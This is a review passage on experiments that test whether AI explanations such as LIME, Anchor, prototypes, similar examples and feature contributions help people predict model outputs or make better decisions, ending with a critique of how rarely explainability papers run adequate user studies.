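Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's answers. They used two tests from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to an input. In the original form of counterfactual simulation, people think of a change to the input that would produce a different answer. Hase and Bansal adapted this second test by showing people an input and the model's answer, changing the input with an algorithm, and asking them to predict the new answer. This version was easier to run on a large scale.

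One neural network judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations took these forms:

- LIME makes many small changes to the input, records the network's answers and fits a weighted sum to them. Participants saw the weights of five features. This is a form of sensitivity analysis.
- Anchor gives a rule, a set of conditions under which the network will very probably return the same answer.
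- The prototype method shows the most similar stored example and the features that mattered most to the match.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in the opposite answer.
- The composite combines all four.

LIME's explanation includes the network's predicted output, so anyone who saw it beside a test question could have copied the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. The forward test had four stages:

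1. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's answers but no explanations.
2. They predicted the network's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers to the same new inputs again, without explanations and without looking back at the examples.

In the counterfactual test, people could see the explanation while they answered, because it explained the original input and the question was about the edited one. Half of the edits changed the network's answer. In the forward test, the network was wrong about half of the inputs, so a participant who just identified the positive reviews would have scored 50%.

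The table shows how many percentage points people gained once they had explanations. The first two columns of figures divide the responses by task, and the last two divide the same responses by test.

| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
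| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes). With twenty comparisons at the 0.05 threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average, so both findings need to be replicated. The other gains are very uncertain because the data come from only 39 test sessions with undergraduates, about four for each combination of explanation and task. The margins of error range from 8 to 13 points either way, so a real five-point improvement in accuracy would usually have gone undetected.

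No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of any gain could come from practice. The prototype method is also itself a neural network, which classifies each input by its nearest prototype. The people who saw prototypes were therefore predicting a different network from the one that LIME and Anchor explained. The two networks were about equally accurate, but one may have been easier to predict.

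One test question shows how an explanation can fail. The network had rated a review positive, and Anchor explained this with a rule that covered only reviews containing the word "bittersweet". The test edited the review, replacing that word with "teary", so the rule didn't help predict the new rating. LIME did list the three words that the edit had changed, but with such small weights that a participant who understood the weights perfectly would have expected the rating to stay positive. It changed to negative, so the weights had misdescribed the network. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were correct after participants saw an explanation.

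Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. For income, the composite got 5.10, second only to LIME's 5.36, but it raised accuracy by just 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they had rated an explanation more highly. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point drop in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. This doesn't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated, as they point out, but it does mean that nobody should use the ratings in place of the test.

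*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people with a learning algorithm and, without that precaution, gave it each input together with the explanation of that same input. With LIME, the algorithm predicted 94.2% of the answers correctly after 16 training examples and all of them after 100. Hase and Bansal's participants reached only 81.9% with LIME on the income task. The algorithm probably did so well because LIME's weights nearly add up to the answer, so its score is weak evidence of what a person could learn from them.

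Researchers have since applied the counterfactual test to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare a model's own written reasons with sentences that describe how much each part of the input mattered.

### Where prior knowledge mattered

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used two tasks, the first on a subject people felt they knew more about. In that task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 participants predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject.

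Some participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw one of four explanations: nearest neighbours, counterfactuals, feature importance or feature contribution. The last two are easy to confuse. Feature importance shows how much the model relies on each input, while feature contribution shows how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. For the woman refused a loan by six points, feature importance would show her that income counts heavily with this lender, and feature contribution would show that her income lowered her score by 10 points compared with a typical applicant.

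Each participant judged 32 cases, some of which the model was confident about and some not. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. Wang and Yin wanted to know whether an explanation helped people in three ways:

- understand the model, which they tested with questions at the end
- recognise when the model was uncertain
- calibrate their trust, which means relying on the model when it deserves it and not otherwise

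On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three aims. On the reoffending task, according to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, feature contribution met more of them, but counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. Wang and Yin had singled out counterfactuals as the kind supposed to resemble how people explain decisions. A likely reason they didn't help is that a counterfactual gives one changed case with the opposite answer, which doesn't show whether the original answer was right.

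A longer study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used three experiments and added a more complex model. Feature contribution still did comparatively well on the familiar subject, even with the complex model. Many explanations still met none of the three criteria on the unfamiliar subject.

It makes sense that knowing the subject would help people use an explanation. Someone who reads that a defendant's age pushed the prediction towards reoffending can consider whether that is reasonable, but may have no idea whether an area's elevation should push a prediction towards spruce. If explanations do depend on such knowledge, they help least where people most need them, because a person who knows nothing about forests has little else to go on.

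But the evidence for this is indirect. The participants reported how much they knew, and people may overestimate their knowledge of crime. The two tasks also differ in their data and difficulty, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. Researchers could test this more directly by teaching half of the participants about forests before giving everyone the forest task.

### Similar examples helped people judge photographs

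Feature weights worked best on the income and reoffending tasks, but similar examples did better in two experiments with photographs. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* asked 501 people to make decisions about mushrooms with the help of an image classifier. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the regions that affected the answer, similar photographs, or named visual concepts that parts of the network responded to. Similar photographs improved people's decisions the most. The effects varied by mushroom, and all three kinds seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one.

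*Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* reported a similar result with 320 lay people and 11 experts. They classified everyday photographs and identified dog breeds, and the researchers had altered some of the pictures to mislead the classifier. Eleven experts are too few to show whether specialists use explanations differently, but most of the other comparisons included no experts.

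The kind of data may be why the best type of explanation varied between experiments. The inputs in an income record have names, so a weight beside each one is easy to interpret. A heat map marks a region of a mushroom but doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture mattered. Similar photographs let people compare these features themselves, though HIVE's bird study found that people's idea of similarity may not match the network's.

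The studies also measured different things, as Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the network's output, whereas the photograph experiments tested whether people made the right decision. A labelled picture of a similar mushroom can help someone identify a mushroom, as a field guide would, even if the network never used the picture. Earlier experiments with drinkers had compared cases with rules, but participants were asked which was more convincing.

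### How much explanations add to the bare answer

People usually see an AI's explanation together with its answer, so the answer may be what helps them rather than the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) therefore compared people who had no AI, people who saw its prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. Seeing any kind of prediction tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation had a meaningful further effect. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

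*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did find a benefit from explanations in decisions about the nutritional content of food. People who saw recommendations with explanations got 74% of their answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw the recommendations alone (p = 0.02), though only 19 people were in the group without explanations. Among participants who saw both kinds of explanation, 68% found the AI that gave deductive explanations, which apply a general rule, more helpful than the one that gave inductive explanations, which offer examples.

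The paper also warns against relying on proxy tasks. In its proxy task, people predicted the AI's recommendation from the explanation, and their success at this may not show how well they would decide with the AI's help. That warning is fair for a hospital that wants better decisions. But inspecting a system includes predicting its answers, so the task is relevant to inspection, though the explanation shouldn't give the answer away.

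Other experiments found that explanations could make decisions worse. In a study described in AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), people matched submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlighted text thought it helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) used a game and a simulated radiology task to test whether several forms of explanation would reduce the errors people make by relying too heavily on a computer's advice. The explanations didn't reduce these errors and sometimes increased them, although people finished faster.

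Because results like these disagreed, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Some of the research they reviewed had found that explanations helped people decide, and some had found only negligible evidence of a benefit. Combining studies makes small effects easier to detect, but it doesn't ensure a fair comparison between kinds of explanation. If most tests of examples used photographs and most tests of feature weights used tables, the average for each kind would partly reflect the type of data. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. That conclusion may depend heavily on one kind of explanation, since at least a dozen of the experiments in the paper's table tested feature importance.

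The design of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) would separate these effects. One condition has no AI, and another shows the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more conditions add an explanation to that information, including similar examples, feature contributions and if-then rules. If people do better with rules than with no AI, a comparison with the second condition shows whether the rules helped or the improvement came from the other information, such as the confidence figure.

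### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most researchers who propose a kind of explanation never test whether it helps people. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five adequate user tests in their survey of twin systems, and listed "the embarrassment of user testing" among the problems their field had to fix.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate for explainable AI as a whole in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 mentioned user evaluation, human feedback or something similar in the title or abstract, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had tested an explanation on people.

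The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "test" or "feedback". Their list didn't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. The abstract of Wang and Yin's paper contains none of the listed combinations, so the search would have missed its experiment with 1,343 participants. Suh and colleagues allow for large errors, and note that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%.

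Counts based on closer reading are higher still. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested explanations on users. That is close to the 21% that Warren and colleagues cite for counterfactuals. In cancer imaging, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* reports that experts or users checked the explanations in 104 of 371 publications, or 28%. But in many of these checks, medical users judged only whether an explanation looked plausible.

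Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 607 papers with user studies. Most did not compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Without a placebo, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or just to the presence of an explanation.

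Finding suitable participants is another problem. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) kept 82 studies and rejected 18 papers because the participants lacked the knowledge the task required, and another 19 because the AI was only simulated. If prior knowledge matters as much as Wang and Yin's results suggest, testing an explanation on lay people could give a seriously wrong estimate of what a doctor would get from it.

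The evidence can't support a general ranking. LIME did best on the income task and similar photographs did best on the mushroom task, but the data, participants and measures all differed. None of these comparisons included a causal chain or a derivation through inherited concepts, although Warren and colleagues tested counterfactuals against causal explanations. Designers can't avoid choosing by showing every explanation together, since Hase and Bansal's composite did not clearly outperform the individual explanations it combined.

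Most of these experiments could detect only large differences, so the explanations without significant effects may still be useful. Reducing Hase and Bansal's margin of error from about nine points to three would require roughly nine times as much data, or about 350 test sessions instead of 39.
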